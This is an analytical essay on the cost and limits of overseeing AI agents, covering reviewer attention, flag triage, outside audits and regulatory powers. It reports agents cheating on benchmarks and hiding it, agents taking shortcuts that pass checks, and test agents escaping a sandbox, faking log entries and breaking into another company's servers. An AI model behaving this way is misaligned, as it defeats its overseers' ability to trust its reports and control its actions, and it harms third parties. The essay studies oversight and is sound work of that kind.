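A regulator that buys enough AI monitoring to cut its response time from twelve months to six doubles its caseload, but the firm still does harm all year. Jin and colleagues call this congestion. Cutting the response time to four months costs more but ends the harm after one case. If the firm also uses AI to cut the cost of a redesign to $100,000, it can profit from any version that lasts more than three months, so four months is no longer fast enough.

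In the example, human review affects how long it takes to recognise each version. Suppose the regulator's AI flags every new version within a month. That would put the firm in the bottom row if the staff could keep up, but the AI produces 1,500 flags a month, 1,400 of them false, and the staff can check only 1,000. The backlog grows by 500 a month and reaches 6,000 flags, or six months' work, after a year. The staff then recognise a new version about seven months after it appears, so the firm goes back to redesigning.

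If the AI flagged the practice in a week instead of a month, that would take only about three weeks off the firm's seven months. Halving the false positives would reduce the flags to 800 a month, which the staff could check as they arrived. Jin and colleagues conclude that when review capacity is the bottleneck, the false-positive rate matters as much as how intensively the regulator looks.

This model is theoretical and concerns firms that deliberately change their conduct. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, a law article, applies the same framework to firms that use algorithms to keep prices high, and suggests that it also fits phishing, robocalls and investment scams. In all these areas, someone profits from staying ahead of the regulator. But an AI company usually wants to fix the failures it finds in its own agents, so the queue is the part of the model that is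 useful for internal monitoring.

### What constant checking does to people

Ten minutes per flag may be too low an estimate. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the 7,230-word log would take about 29 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. If each flag took that long, the 50,930 flags in the earlier example would take about 24,500 hours.

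Reading only an agent's answer is quicker than checking its work, but can miss a failure. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing AI agents on routine research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging the speeds of all the flies. It produced a tidy file, and its numbers fell within the permitted range. The team had to go through the agent's work to find that it had used the speed of a single fly instead of the group's average. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, but the same shortcut with a different fly could have given a wrong answer.

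The laboratory also had a quicker kind of check. When an agent had to classify a fly's leg movements, the lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if the two lines did not alternate, something had already gone wrong. This check takes seconds, but only someone who knows how flies walk can do it. It also wouldn't catch a mistake that shifted every label by one video frame, which can happen when an agent moves data between two programming languages that number items differently.

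People who supervise agents as they work also face what researchers call approval fatigue. After approving many harmless permission requests, they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse over time because using AI agents weakens the skills needed to oversee them. They build on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that operators of automated systems get less practice as the systems improve, and so are least prepared when they have to take over.

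Mitchell and colleagues review evidence that experienced programmers took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assuming that code was correct because it had passed its tests. They also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's responses, so careless approvals could teach the next model that the approved behaviour was fine.

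Their position paper draws on studies of many activities, including essay writing, so it doesn't establish how much worse a person gets at supervising agents after, say, six months. Passi is an author of both this paper and the laboratory study, so the two are not fully independent.

Approval rates for agents' requests would not establish whether users are paying attention, either. If 98% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user approves 98% of all requests, and a user who clicks "yes" every time approves 100%. The difference is only two percentage points, but it includes every request the user should have refused. To measure attention, a company would have to plant requests that users should refuse and count how many they approve.

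Better AI may make human attention more expensive. In a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, summarised by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. An organisation may then reasonably delay adopting the better AI, accept occasional failures with no human check, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps its staff alert.

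Suppose checking an item carefully takes effort that a reviewer values at $2. The employer can't see the effort, so it pays a bonus for every item that causes no trouble. A careless reviewer also collects the bonus unless the item contains a failure. To make care worthwhile, the bonus has to be at least $40 per item if one item in 20 contains a failure, and at least $2,000 if one in 1,000 does.

Paying for each failure caught would be much cheaper on average, but a reviewer who handles six items an hour would wait about a month between payments and would have a reason to exaggerate what they found. Planted failures help with both problems. If the employer hides a known failure in one item out of 20, it can pay $40 for each one the reviewer catches, or about $2 per item. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff watch. The method works only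 if the planted failures resemble the real ones, which is hard to ensure for failures that nobody has seen yet.

Reviewers could also skip the items the AI is confident about, if its confidence predicts whether it is right. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how much checking this avoids on six kinds of document work that financial firms do, such as extracting terms from fund documents and screening names against a list. The tests covered four AI models, each set up in three ways. Ahuja calculated what share of the output a person would have to check to keep remaining errors to 1%.

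| How the AI tool worked | Accuracy | Share a person must check | Tests in which errors stayed within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave answers only | 96% | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Cited sources and stated its confidence | 95% | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| Also checked its own work | 95% | 44% | 16 of 20 |

Asking for sources and a confidence level therefore halved the work. But even with an AI that was right 95% of the time, people had to check half of what it produced, because its stated confidence often didn't show which answers were wrong. On summaries of long documents, that confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The self-checking tool took almost twice as long as the one that only cited sources, and reduced review only slightly. Ahuja treats its worse record on errors as a warning, though the difference is one test out of 20. Most of the documents were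 synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so firms would probably have to check more in practice.

### Sending fewer flags to people

Someone who thinks price is the main limit might reply that computing can replace much of this attention. A company could send each flag to a second AI auditor, rank the flags by severity, or have people read only a random sample.

This example uses the same million transcripts, with 980 real failures among the 50,930 flags, and assumes that 50 of the 980 are severe. A second auditor forwards 90% of the real failures and 10% of the false alarms. A ranking system puts 80% of the severe failures in its top group, along with 5% of everything else. The table also assumes that people spend ten minutes on each flag and always judge it correctly.

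| What people read | Flags | Hours | Real failures found | Severe failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 50,930 | 8,490 | 980 | 50 |
| Flags that pass a second check | 5,877 | 980 | 882 | 45 |
| Top-ranked flags | 2,584 | 430 | About 87 | 40 |
| A random 1,000 flags | 1,000 | 167 | About 19 | About 1 |
| Top-ranked flags after a second check | 328 | 55 | About 78 | 36 |

The second check removes almost nine-tenths of the work but loses 98 failures. It also makes the remaining work easier to do well. Reviewers who read every flag encounter a real failure about once in 52 flags, while those who read only the flags that pass the second check encounter one about every seven. If Bastani and Cachon are right, keeping the second group alert should be much cheaper.

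These savings depend on the second auditor making different mistakes from the first. If it shared many of the first auditor's misreadings and passed on half of the false alarms instead of a tenth, people would have to read nearly 26,000 flags, which would take 4,300 hours.

Ranking finds most of the severe failures quickly, but only if the AI model doing it can identify what matters. *how good are slop vestigators* describes a benchmark that scored AI models' incident investigations mainly on how many of the known findings they reported. The best model averaged 51.5%, and another did worse partly because it prioritised its findings badly. Investigating a whole incident is harder than sorting single flags, but a company shouldn't assume that its ranking will catch 80% of the severe cases until people have read some of the lowest-ranked flags.

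Random sampling finds very few failures, but it is the best of these methods for estimating how common they are. If 19 of 1,000 sampled flags are real, the full set probably contains between about 550 and 1,400 real failures. The range is wide, but calculating it doesn't require knowing the auditor's false-positive rate, and reviewing the sample takes one person about a month. The estimate leaves out failures that the auditor never flagged, so reviewers would also need to sample some unflagged transcripts.

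Companies could also save time on each flag by asking people narrower questions. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) develops a way to do this for reviews of scientific papers. An AI model first scores several aspects of a paper, and a rule then selects which of them a human reviewer should score too. A reviewer of transcripts could similarly judge one disputed step instead of the whole run. Cutting the time per flag from ten minutes to five would halve every figure in the hours column.

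Combining the second check with the ranking cuts the work from 8,490 hours to 55 and still finds 36 of the 50 severe failures. These figures are invented, and the real reduction would probably be smaller, but reading would remain the main obstacle only if it were far smaller. A company that cares mostly about severe failures and can accept missing some may already have enough human attention, though one that has to catch all 50 still needs people to read everything.

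### An alert that people read

None of these methods helps if people read an alert and decide to do nothing. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a security monitoring tool warned OpenAI of suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using their improvised message board to move through the company's network. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. A month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

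By the time OpenAI understood what had happened, its agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and taken full control of at least one. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

The monitoring tool had worked, and staff had investigated what it found. A cheaper or more accurate auditor would have given them the same warning. A simple shortage of attention probably doesn't explain the failure either, since the staff looked closely enough to find the source. They seem to have misjudged how serious it was, perhaps because the test required these agents to attack computer systems.

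One remedy is to decide beforehand which findings stop a run, so that an on-call engineer doesn't have to make the case for interrupting colleagues' work. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations give the job of oversight only to people who have the time, training and authority to step in. A rule that automatically stops every flagged run would go further, but in the example of a million transcripts it would interrupt 49,950 harmless runs, or 4,995 if a second auditor had to agree first. A company might accept that in internal tests, where a pause wastes some computing time and delays the work. It would be much less willing to accept it for agents working for customers.

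## The view that access and legal power are the limit

OpenAI held the only records of how its agents reasoned during the attack on Hugging Face, and it decided who could read them. People who see access as the main limit on oversight think the same problem affects most serious questions about AI. Cheap AI auditors, good sampling and attentive reviewers help answer the questions a company permits. But a company has the most reason to refuse questions whose answers could hurt it, and outsiders can't overcome a refusal by spending more.

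### What OpenAI let the investigators ask

The day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a list of what outsiders would need in order to investigate such an incident. According to The Decoder, METR said they should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. For a deeper inquiry, METR also suggested removing parts of the training data to study their influence.

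OpenAI gave the investigators the transcripts and the interviews, but did not let them run the research model behind most of the attack or investigate its training. They could ask for more data but could not look through OpenAI's systems themselves, so they relied on the company's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted. They saw no sign that the assurance was false.

OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It said that on 26 June a model first gained administrator access to the company's software store, which the agents used as a message board, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The transcripts supported the end date, but the agreement did not let the investigators check the start date. The agreement also excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure and the question of whether they had used the same board to attack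 anyone else. That question mattered because OpenAI has said that the incident also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

Six of the seven questions resembled ones on METR's list. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test contributed. METR found that it did. The test's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the permitted way. The agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or whether its own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. A customer deciding whether to trust OpenAI would probably care more about these questions than about the seven in the agreement.

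OpenAI's control extended to publication. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used, though METR could state where important redactions occurred.

METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI brought outsiders in during its own inquiry and twice invited them back when they found gaps. METR took no payment but accepted free computing credits.

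Critics doubt that such an arrangement can be independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and close ties to the industry, and the company can revoke any authority it has. The essay is about Anthropic's plan to bring METR in, but its objections apply to OpenAI too. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with close personal ties to a client would normally have to leave the audit to somebody else.

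METR is comparing the investigation with earlier practice, in which outsiders mostly tested models through the interfaces that customers use, and it was a clear improvement on that. The critics are comparing it with a financial audit or a bank inspection. It falls well short of those, since a bank can't choose which two and a half weeks of its accounts an examiner will read. METR still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, so its answers seem trustworthy within the limits of what it examined, but OpenAI's considerable influence over the questions is a more serious weakness.

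### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* was written before the incident, but its AI Assurance Levels (AALs) help describe what was missing. The levels rank audits by how much auditors can see and how much they have to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor sees and can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Relies heavily on information from the company, and mainly assesses one system | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
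| **AAL-2** | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and assesses risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| **AAL-3** | Takes fewer assumptions for granted, and examines the full range of systems, internal processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| **AAL-4** | Sees enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

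This information includes the model's internals, its training, how the company divides its computing power, records of decisions, and interviews with staff. Auditors would get more of it at higher levels. Most outside assessments in early 2026 used only public information and products, so they would not reveal whether a company had withheld a bad result. Companies that granted deeper access usually did so under private contracts and could influence the timing, scope and publication of the findings.

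On this scale, the Hugging Face investigation was at AAL-1, with some of the access expected at AAL-2. The investigators saw sensitive records that few outsiders had seen before, but they examined one incident rather than the company as a whole. They also depended on OpenAI for many of the facts about how it had selected the data, and they could not have ruled out deception by the company.

The proposal also includes rules to keep auditors independent. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships with AI companies, work under standard terms so that companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A separate body would accredit and discipline them, much as an American board oversees the firms that audit listed companies. Findings would lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer held, which might happen within weeks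 for an AI system. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which carry out such assessments and would gain from a rule requiring them. This interest is a reason to look closely at the details, but it doesn't affect whether the comparison with other industries is sound.

### Evaluators with desks inside the company

By September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies had promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic then gave six METR staff company equipment, workspace, and internal tools like those its own risk assessment teams use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish what it finds, and Anthropic says it can't veto publication. Anthropic can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, but it decides what falls within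 them. It has compared the arrangement to that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise, but those examiners have legal authority, and a bank can't ask them to leave.

The first results show that evaluators can have deeper access yet be able to publish less of their evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or cut any passage, but Anthropic cut nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had much deeper access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

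The older review looks more open only because it relied on one document, Anthropic's internal risk report, and so had less to redact. The later assessment used internal data on computing, staffing and AI use, and about fifteen interviews. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Readers know METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but they can't check much of its reasoning. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, so the missing evidence could matter a lot.

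In return, the approach to risk assessment that METR published in October 2026 allows it to disclose that a company has made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The public can then at least tell which conclusions it has to take on trust. METR also used its access to disagree with Anthropic, which suggests that it is not a purely captive evaluator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

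OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed. It can choose its own priorities within that run, sample versions of the model saved during training, and read the training transcripts and monitoring records. Although OpenAI still chose the run, this access is much closer to METR's July list than what it had in the Hugging Face case, because METR can question a model before release and run experiments on it.

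In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Apollo, one of the assessors, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

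GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. This would prevent a company from admitting assessors only when it expected a good result. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give the findings little weight.

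Even with full access to a company's offices and files, an evaluator might not know what result would count as safe. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), one of the Hugging Face investigators, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. A financial auditor compares accounts with settled rules, but AI companies seldom make standardised claims about risk that anyone could show to be false, and there is no agreed method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra proposes publishing more of the evidence so that other researchers can help develop the standards, but redactions on the scale of Anthropic's make that harder.

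### What public authorities can demand

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require a developer to hand over documents and other information. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require access to the model through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

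The Commission can back these demands with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market.

By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

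Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to this sort of testing. It exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, which helps this argument. But the exemption for testing before release doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and the agents broke into another company's working servers. OpenAI did not plan that, so a court would have to decide whether a sealed test becomes a real-world one when agents get out of it. The argument for an exemption is weaker for the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the public could already use it.

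If the exemption did cover the incident, the Commission's powers would be weakest over models in training and internal use. Those are companies' newest and least tested models, so on this view they are the ones over which outsiders most need such powers.

American authorities have weaker legal powers. A letter from a member of Congress is only a request, but a congressional committee can compel an answer with a subpoena, and a state attorney general can usually demand documents when investigating a suspected breach of state law. After the Hugging Face incident, the House Science Committee met representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and Hugging Face at a briefing on 15 September. METR's *Updates* records that its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate two weeks later. Briefings and testimony can put pressure on a company, but they don't let anyone run its models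 or search its logs.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but it defines those incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and began in a test, though that test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, but a less open company could have argued that it owed the state no report.

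Legal duties also depend on someone being able to check the answers. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that governments and outside evaluators might soon be unable to verify companies' claims about loss of control without deeper access, which could undermine the AI Act, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but leaves open what this means in practice.

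### Who can afford to use the powers

An authority needs staff and money to get answers using its legal powers. Early budgets and staffing plans show the scale of the main public bodies. The UK government provided an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024 for the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The European Commission planned in 2024 to employ about 140 people at its AI Office, whose duties range from supporting innovation to enforcing the AI Act.

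The American centre's founding budget would have paid for the computing in 25 investigations like METR's, with nothing left for staff. At the $2.7 million estimated earlier for two months' computing, it would have covered three. Private money is now more plentiful. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That is at least $200 million a year each, twenty times the American centre's founding budget.

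Qualified staff may be harder to find than computing power. METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. That is nearly 140 person-days at five days a week, compared with 18 person-days on the premises at OpenAI. At a hypothetical $2,000 a day, the work would cost $275,000, which a government could easily afford. But few people can do it, and AI companies want to hire them too. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly says in the EconoTimes report that access is of little use to reviewers without expertise in the kind of system they are examining.

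A regulator with legal powers can make the company do some of the work of answering its questions, for example by requiring it to supply logs in a usable form. METR had no such power and had to estimate the missing timestamps itself.

Who pays the evaluators also affects which findings could lose them income. When the examined company pays, as in financial auditing, funding grows with the industry, but an auditor who displeases a client may lose the next contract. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so an alarming finding could hurt its sales even if Anthropic never pressured it.

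METR avoids the payment problem by relying on donors. OpenAI's $400,000 in credits was less than 0.6% of the $71 million METR had just raised, so it probably bought little influence. METR depends far more on AI companies inviting it back, which donors can't guarantee.

Public funding gives politicians, rather than the company, power over the evaluator. The cuts at the US tax agency and the retreat on methane rules, described earlier, show how quickly a government can lose interest in enforcement. A legislature can also keep an office open without giving it enough money to investigate anyone.

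Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms and search engines instead pay the Commission an annual fee towards the cost of supervising them, capped at 0.05% of each company's worldwide net income. The companies can't choose their supervisor or stop paying because they dislike a finding. Of the existing methods, this seems to protect the supervisor's independence best.

This fee would need changes to suit AI. A company with $10 billion in net income would pay at most $5 million, enough for about twelve computing bills like METR's, and a company that made no profit would pay nothing, however powerful its models. A fee based on turnover or spending on computing would avoid this. The method for calculating the fee also needs a secure legal basis. In 2025 an EU court annulled the fees charged to Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind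 of legal act, though the court left the fees in force while the Commission corrected the error. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them.

### Is a refusal just a high price?

Those who see price as the main limit reply that companies often refuse access because it could leak trade secrets, breach customers' privacy or let someone steal a dangerous model. If technology can reduce those risks, more companies should grant access. Access would then be another part of the price of a query, which engineers could work to lower.

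Some tools for auditing sensitive data without sharing it already exist. An auditor's program can run on a sealed machine inside the company, and the machine sends out only the results that both sides have agreed to release. The machine's chip can certify which program ran. METR's twelve searches of the transcripts could in principle have worked this way, without anyone from METR handling the raw text. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a similar method, in which an AI model summarises or analyses material too sensitive to share, though the auditor then has to trust that model.

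A company can also prove that it hasn't altered its records by computing a short digital fingerprint of its logs each day and giving it to an outside party. If anyone later changes, adds or removes an entry, the fingerprint no longer matches. This costs very little, and would have given METR stronger evidence than OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted. It can't show that an entry was true when it was recorded, and in the Hugging Face case some agents had faked entries as they worked.

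For questions about customers' data, the company can answer with totals instead of records. A technique called differential privacy adds random noise to each total, so that nobody can work out whether a particular customer's transcript was in the data. If each customer supplies at most one transcript, the typical error in a count is about

1.4 / *ε*

where *ε* measures how much privacy the answer gives up. A smaller *ε* means more privacy and more noise. The losses from separate questions add up, so the overseer has a fixed allowance to divide between them. With an allowance of 1, a single question has a typical error of 1.4 transcripts. If the overseer asks 100 questions, each gets an *ε* of 0.01 and a typical error of 140.

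Privacy-preserving queries work well for measuring common failures but poorly for investigating rare ones. Suppose the company has a million transcripts. If a failure occurs in 2% of them, or 20,000, an error of 140 in the count hardly matters, but the same error would hide a failure that occurs in only ten. The overseer could get more accurate answers by asking fewer questions, but still could not read the ten transcripts to find out what went wrong.

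The limits on the Hugging Face investigation give a rougher test of how much these methods could achieve.

| Limit on the investigators | Could secure access have removed it? |
|---|---|
| They could not run the main model | Probably, if OpenAI had kept a copy running in an isolated facility |
| They could not search OpenAI's systems directly | Partly, by running approved searches inside those systems |
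| They could quote only thirty passages of reasoning | No, because they had already read the passages and the limit was on publishing them |
| They could examine only 26 June to 13 July | No, because OpenAI set the dates |
| They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or repairs | No, because the agreement excluded these subjects |

Better technology might have removed the first limit and eased the second. The others came from decisions about what the investigators could ask and what the public could read. Anthropic's redactions also came from a decision about what the public could read. A sealed machine can let an evaluator examine a secret without leaking it to competitors, but the public still has to trust the evaluator's account of it.

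A company's decision can be written as a comparison. It has reason to accept an outside review if

*R* + *F* > *S* + *H*

where *R* is what it expects to gain in reputation and sales, *F* the expected penalty for refusing, *S* the expected cost of lost secrets and staff time, and *H* the expected damage from what the review might find. Secure access reduces *S* but leaves *H* alone.

Suppose two hypothetical companies each expect a review to bring them $5 million in benefits and cost them $10 million in secrets and staff time, and neither faces a penalty for refusing. The first has little to hide and expects the findings to do $1 million in damage, while the second knows of serious problems and expects $20 million. Both refuse. If secure access cuts the cost in secrets and staff time to $2 million, the first company accepts, because its total cost is now $3 million. The second still refuses,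 and would even if that cost fell to zero. With the cost at $2 million, it would accept if refusing carried an expected penalty above $17 million, such as a 10% chance of a $200 million fine.

Cheaper access would therefore help overseers most with the companies that worry them least. It would also make a refusal more informative. A company that turns down an outside review today can plausibly cite the risk to its secrets, and customers, insurers and regulators can't easily tell whether that is the real reason. That reason will be much less believable once a safe way to share the records is cheap and widely used.

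## Which failures automated investigation finds and which it misses

An overseer who has obtained the records still has to decide how many questions to ask about them. If cheap questions reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought of, reading all the records is worthwhile, as Steinhardt hopes. If they mostly find more examples of the same few kinds, a modest sample would work almost as well, and the falling price of questions would matter less.

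### What reading found that scores had hidden

Most tests of AI agents report only whether the agent completed each task. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2025), wanted to know how many successes came from cheating, but had too many transcripts to check by hand. It had three AI reviewers check each transcript, using a list of known ways to cheat on that test and an "other" category. CAISI also gave the reviewers the intended solution, which it says made them more reliable at spotting shortcuts. People then confirmed every case of successful cheating.

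| Test | How agents cheated | Successful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 hacking puzzles | Found the answer in online write-ups | 3 by GPT-5, 1 by o3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 software bugs | Read a later version of the code, with the bug already fixed | 2 by o3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Wrote code that passed the tests without fixing the bug | 5 by o4-mini |
| CVE-Bench, 15 hacking tasks | Produced the required effect without using the intended flaw | Several, by five models |

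On CVE-Bench, for example, GPT-4o was supposed to make a server hang by exploiting a particular flaw. Instead, it sent endless random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring program accepted this. CAISI found that failed attempts at such shortcuts were far more common and did not affect the scores. All 14 models in one comparison tried at least once to guess a Cybench answer, and none guessed correctly.

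AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that newer models also cheat: every model it checked tried to on cybersecurity tests. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats these as lower bounds because its AI monitor misses some cases. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning, and when AISI asked them afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. An overseer therefore has to read what the models did, which takes longer than reading what they wrote about it.

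At rates like these, though, a reviewer would need to read only about 40 random runs. By the sampling formula given earlier, that many would have a 95% chance of including a case of cheating, even for the model that cheated least.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) looked for a wider range of failures. They ran nine models on nine tests, a total of 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000 in computing. They used Docent to check 1,634 transcripts from three of the tests against a rubric. In eight cases an agent had found the test's answers online. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, so its low score was a poor measure of its ability. Some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. A web agent that leaks a user's card details scores zero on such a test, the same as one that declines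 to answer.

Kapoor and colleagues' most important discovery concerned TAU-bench Airline, a test that simulates an airline's customer service desk. The test's official code included an agent with some worked examples, and they found from the transcripts that real test questions were among those examples. They learned this only after they had paid for the runs, and they threw out the results.

Some of the same researchers returned to that test about seven months later in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They measured how often an agent completes the same task in all five attempts, and found that mistakes and ambiguities in the tasks had led the test to understate leading agents' performance by nearly 50%. The transcripts also contained errors that would probably cause serious trouble with real customers. Steinhardt co-wrote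 the paper, and several other co-authors build or use transcript tools, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but anyone with the transcripts can check the examples.

The leaderboard also had errors that its makers missed when they read transcripts. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports three, which outsiders found from published files without running any agents. The maintainers confirmed all three within five weeks. The errors were in the software that runs, scores, prices and stores the tests, where a reviewer who only reads what the agents did has no reason to look. People seldom re-examine this software once a leaderboard is public.

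Reading transcripts clearly reveals failures that scores don't show, but it is less clear that it reveals new kinds of failure. CAISI acknowledges that METR, Scale AI and users of SWE-bench had already caught models cheating, and it searched for one SWE-bench trick because those users had reported it. Much of its work consisted of counting cases of known failures. The leaked airline questions are a better example of a new discovery.

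### Provoking failures that rarely happen

Some failures are so rare that they may not occur in any stored transcript. Researchers can train an investigator agent to find prompts that cause them. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) trained such agents to find many different prompts that produce the same behaviour, rather than just one. The paper studied only single exchanges and warned that an agent might learn to exploit the AI judge that scores its results.

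When the behaviour is too rare for the agent to learn from, Transluce uses the lower bound mentioned earlier, which it calls the propensity bound and calculates from a helper model's proposed responses. For a given prompt, let *M*(*y*) be the probability that the system gives response *y*, *q*(*y*) the probability that the helper proposes it, and *s*(*y*) the judge's score, between 0 and 1. A bound of this kind can be written as

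log(average score of the system's responses) ≥ average of [log *s*(*y*) + log *M*(*y*) − log *q*(*y*)]

where the average on the right is over the helper's proposals.

Suppose a system can give a dangerous answer in 100 different wordings, each with a probability of one in a million. The true rate is one in 10,000. If the helper proposes all 100 wordings equally often, *q* is 1/100, and dividing one in a million by 1/100 gives a bound of one in 10,000, which equals the true rate. If it proposes only ten of the wordings, equally often, *q* is 1/10 and the bound drops to one in 100,000. A poor helper makes the bound too low but never too high. An overseer who only sampled responses would need about 30,000 to be 95% sure of seeing at least one dangerous answer.

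The calculation needs the probability that the system gives each response, which outsiders can usually get only for models whose weights are public. The profile of Transluce in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* lists versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, all open models, among those Transluce examined. For closed models, limited access can restrict what outsiders can find out even about behaviour.

The bound also applies only to prompts the investigator writes. As Schwettmann points out, these methods don't show how likely such situations are in real use. If a system misbehaves in 1% of its responses to a situation that arises once in 100,000 conversations, the failure occurs once in ten million conversations. An overseer needs real user data or a realistic simulation of users to find out how common the situation is.

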